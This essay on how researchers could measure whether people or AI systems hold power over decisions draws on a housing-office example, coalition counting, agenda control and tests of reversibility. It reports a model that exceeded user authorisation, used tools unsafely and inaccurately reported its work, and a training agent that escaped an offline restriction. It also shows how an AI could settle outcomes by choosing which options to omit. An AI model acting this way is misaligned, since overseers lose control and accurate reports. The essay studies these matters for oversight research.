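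Blind re-decision can also stop working over time. Staff who have read the AI's decisions for five years may learn to decide as it does, and the 15% may shrink to 5% even though nobody overrides decisions more often. This is a mild version of the problem of shaped wants. The researcher could compare the staff's answers with those of officials who have never used the system, or with decisions made before it arrived. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes a similar precaution. He sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

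### A cancelled release and a quarter of the research

People have won some important open disputes over AI. OpenAI had planned to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it in September after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate reports of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

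A researcher who required visible conflict as evidence of power could count this as a human victory. OpenAI wanted the model to stay within its instructions, the model did not always do so, and OpenAI withheld it. The case is good evidence that the company can refuse to release a model it has already built. It is weaker evidence about who prevails once a system is in use, because OpenAI's safety team found the conflict only by looking for it. A user who relies on an inaccurate report of what the model did may not know there is anything to object to.

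At Anthropic, a good deal of AI work went ahead in the same months without any comparable dispute. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's announcement that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, explains that AI leads a task, on the scale used, if it does most of the work from a high-level request while people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

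Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over. The ratings therefore came from Anthropic's own product, and a different rater might have distinguished between helping and leading differently.

According to the same article, Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or roughly 21,000. A second monitor, which checks work afterwards, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review and passed about 50 of these to people. Employees presumably saw much of the work in other ways, so 50 a week isn't all the human review. But we can't infer what people wanted from which decisions were blocked and which went ahead, because software did the blocking and nobody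 could have looked at most of the decisions that went ahead.

The 26% figure measures who did the work, and people might have chosen the same experiments or quite different ones if they had led it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research from August to October 2026 with access to staff and unpublished results. It concluded that human researchers remained in control and used the models mostly as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

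An outside check is worth more than a company's rating of itself, but readers have to take much of METR's check on trust. Anthropic could redact confidential material, and Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions.

### Counting the decisions AI makes

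If disputes reveal so little, we might instead measure how much AI decides. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) proposes this among other measures. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, people could gradually lose influence, even if no AI system seeks power and no person loses a dispute with one. Looking only for visible conflict would be a poor way to detect this loss early.

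"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For politics, it proposes measures such as the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. Researchers could collect some of this data even if no one had complained.

The forum post objects that many such measures can't distinguish between uses of AI that reduce people's power and uses that increase it. If programmers all have AI write their code, they may simply be getting more done. Anthropic's employees may be an example. In informal polls, those using its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive. Self-reports like these may well be too high, but people who can carry out many more of their own plans have gained what Stone called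 "power to". Kulveit and colleagues list the distinction between helping people and displacing their influence as an open research question.

Two housing offices could each let AI make 80% of their decisions. In the first, the director understands how the system weighs income against rent and can make it favour larger families when she wants to. In the second, nobody knows why the system decides as it does, and every attempt to adjust it has unpredictable results. AI makes the same share of decisions in both, but only the first director can get what she wants. The post makes a similar point with an unlabelled remote control for the whole universe, which would let its owner change anything but not choose what to change.

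Boudreaux would also watch how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task one system handles. He cares mainly about trends, since each step in handing over decisions may be reasonable by itself. But a fall in overrides can be mistaken for a loss of influence if one ignores a fall in disagreement. Suppose the housing office's overrides fall from 50 to 25 the following year, while blind re-decision shows that disagreements have fallen from 1,500 to 500. The share of disagreements that staff act on has then risen from about 3% to 5%.

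### Decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), the mathematician Alvin Moon and Boudreaux try to measure influence from the way a group makes decisions, without waiting for a conflict. They start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive if, whenever its members all agree, the group chooses what they want, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

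They propose tracking, over time, how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Suppose a committee of five settles the housing office's hardest cases by majority vote. Any three members who agree can decide a case, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The city then gives some of the seats to AI systems.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | People only | People and AI | AI only |
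|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Two people, three AI systems | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

There are still ten minimal coalitions of three members each, so the change shows only in who belongs to them. With two AI seats, the three people can decide a case by themselves if they all agree. Adding a third AI seat takes that ability away from the people and lets the AI systems decide without them. This would be true even if every vote for the next ten years were unanimous and a study of contested decisions had no cases to examine.

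Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement, because AI systems gain a share in the decision. Human disenfranchisement happens when people lose their share, as they would if the city cut the committee from five people to three. There would then be only three minimal coalitions of two people each, and fewer people would have a say, although no AI system had gained a vote.

The third pathway is agenda control, in which AI shapes the alternatives people can choose from. This is close to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by confining decisions to safe matters, and Boudreaux calls it "practically invisible". AI can control the agenda even if people keep every vote. For example, an AI system might prepare the shortlist from which three managers choose a builder.

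| Manager | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Archer | Birch | Cole |
| Ben | Birch | Cole | Archer |
| Carla | Cole | Archer | Birch |

In a vote between two builders, Archer beats Birch, Birch beats Cole, and Cole beats Archer, each time by two votes to one. The system can make any of the three win by leaving out one name. Archer wins if it omits Cole, Birch wins if it omits Archer, and Cole wins if it omits Birch. The managers openly disagree, two of them prevail, and nobody overrules them. A researcher reading the minutes would correctly report how the managers voted, but would conclude that they had decided the outcome when the system had settled it by choosing which name to omit.

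To detect this, the researcher has to count coalitions over all three builders, not just the two on the shortlist. If no group of managers can put the missing builder back, no group is decisive in its favour. To count this way, she has to find out which options the AI left out. She could have someone compile a shortlist independently and compare it with the AI's, which is blind re-decision applied to the agenda.

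Voting rules also show only formal influence. If the five people on the committee always vote as an AI adviser recommends, all ten minimal coalitions still consist of people. And three AI seats might belong to copies of one model that always agree, so their three votes would reflect a single judgment. Counting coalitions is therefore most informative alongside evidence of how members decide.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux intend this as a fixed point for measuring how much influence humans have lost. But the condition can hold without any AI. If five people can act only by unanimous vote, the only minimal coalition is all five of them. So a researcher also has to look at who belongs to the coalition, which is Moon and Boudreaux's third measure.

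### Whose power is it?

When the AI refuses an application and staff let the refusal stand, whether the AI has power over the applicant depends, on the philosopher Seth Lazar's account, on who controls the system. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) takes Dahl's 1957 idea as the minimum for having power over someone and adds a test for machines. Roughly, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could have acted otherwise, and isn't under another agent's effective control. If the people who design or deploy a system effectively control it, they have the power. If the system has learned its own way of deciding, and works too fast and on too large a scale for them to control, the power may belong to the system.

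In the housing office, the director might review the 60 files on which staff and the AI differed and agree with the AI on 55. If she had chosen its rules so that it would decide as she would, the staff would have lost influence to her, not to the AI. The applicants would still be subject to a person's power. Someone who reported only that "humans" had lost influence in 1,450 decisions would miss that the director had gained it.

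But the director's agreement could also be luck. Suppose the company that supplies the system updates it, and refusals rise by one percentage point without her noticing. That is only 100 extra refusals in her office, but 20,000 across 200 offices of the same size that use the system. Lazar would call this a matter of concentration, meaning how many people someone has power over. He distinguishes it from the degree of power, which is how strongly it affects each person, and from its scope, which is how much of their lives it covers. Whoever controls the system in all the offices can have a great deal of power even if its effect in each one is small.

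Lazar seems to differ between papers on when an AI system, rather than the people behind it, exercises power. *Automatic Authorities* treats ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. But a note in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) says that a person's social relation with a bot can so far be reduced to relations with the people who design or deploy it, though generative AI may change this. The two claims are compatible if a relationship is separate from the power within it, but it is then unclear why the power shouldn't be traced back to the same people.

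His test of effective control is useful even without settling this, because much of it can be investigated. If the director can change how the system treats large families, she controls that part of its behavior. If neither she nor the supplier can, it would be a mistake to blame either of them for the refusals as if they had chosen each one, though they would still be responsible for continuing to use the system.

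### What open conflict can still establish

Disputes remain valuable because other people can check them. Each of the 50 overrides actually happened and left a record of who objected, when, and what happened next. The estimate of 1,500 disagreements comes from blind re-decision, which relies on what staff would have done, and they may decide a file more carelessly when nobody's rent depends on it. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the effort they put into those 400 files.

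People also may not stay quiet. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that both include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would limit it, such as strikes, political movements and changes in public attitudes. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, screenwriters went on strike partly over AI and demanded rules to protect their work.

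This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats people as passive. If AI threatens people's livelihoods, some will probably resist, and researchers will have disputes to study. Kulveit and his colleagues do consider revolt, but they expect that governments with AI-powered security forces could prevent it. This prediction about what such forces could do needs separate evidence.

Jedlička's examples give less reason to think that resistance works. He grants that early machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. People are also unlikely to resist what they don't notice. A weaver could see the power loom that was taking his work, but a builder left off a shortlist may never learn that it existed. Open conflict is therefore likely to be better evidence about jobs than about agendas, and a researcher who finds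 plenty of conflict over jobs shouldn't assume that people would have spoken up about agendas.

### Three tests for a quiet system

Blind re-decision compares the AI's answers with what people would have decided. It can't establish whether anyone could make the AI decide differently. To find that out, the researcher has to change the AI's instructions and see whether its decisions change to match, which is the test described earlier for a city engineer or a federal agency.

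With AI, she can often run this test far more cleanly than with a city council, because she can usually give the system the same 400 files twice. Suppose 40 of them arrived up to a week late, and the director now wants the office to accept late applications. Under the old instructions, the AI grants 4 of the 40. Under the new ones it grants 34. Dahl's measure of the director's power over these decisions, through that instruction, is

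*M* = 34/40 − 4/40 = 0.75.

The other 360 files serve as a check, because the new instruction shouldn't affect them. If 18 of those decisions also change, the instruction had effects the director didn't ask for, unless the changes are due to chance. Some AI systems give slightly different answers each time, so the researcher should also run the files twice under the old instructions to see how much the decisions vary. Because of what OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra, the researcher should examine the decisions themselves, not the AI's description of them. A good result for a rule about dates may not hold for an instruction to be "fair".

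People may be unable to do without an AI even if it follows every instruction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone doesn't permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Whether they have these depends on whether they could reverse the delegation in practice. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, including whether they still have the expertise. Boudreaux warns that people may lose the necessary skills, and that removing AI from many institutions at once could be very costly.

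The housing office could try this by switching the system off for a fortnight. The system handles about 40 applications each working day. If staff can now decide only 15, they will fall behind by 25 a day, and after 100 working days 2,500 families will be waiting. The director would then have a formal right to turn off the AI, but using it for long would leave too many families waiting. If staff can manage 35, she could probably do without the system while she found a replacement.

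OpenAI had to use a power of this kind on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training got round a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI halted the training run about two and a half hours later. The incident is evidence that OpenAI could stop the run, though not immediately. Such a delay would hardly matter in an office that makes 40 decisions a day, but it could matter a great deal with agents that take thousands of actions an hour, and stopping them doesn't undo what they have already done.

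| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blind re-decision | How often people would have decided differently | Whether they would still object after hearing the reasons, and whether they could change anything |
| Changed instructions | Whether decisions follow what a particular person wants | Whether that person could manage without the system, or stop it if it disobeyed |
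| A trial of reversal | Whether people can stop the system, undo its decisions or take over the work, and at what cost | Whether they would notice that they needed to |

The tests can give different results for the same office. Staff might agree with the AI in 99% of blind cases even though it ignores every new instruction. Their agreement would be luck, and it would end when their policy changed. Or staff might disagree with the AI in 15% of cases while it follows the director's instructions closely and the office can run without it for months. The director would have firm control over a system that her staff often think is wrong, and whether they ever override it would depend partly on what she does to people who try.
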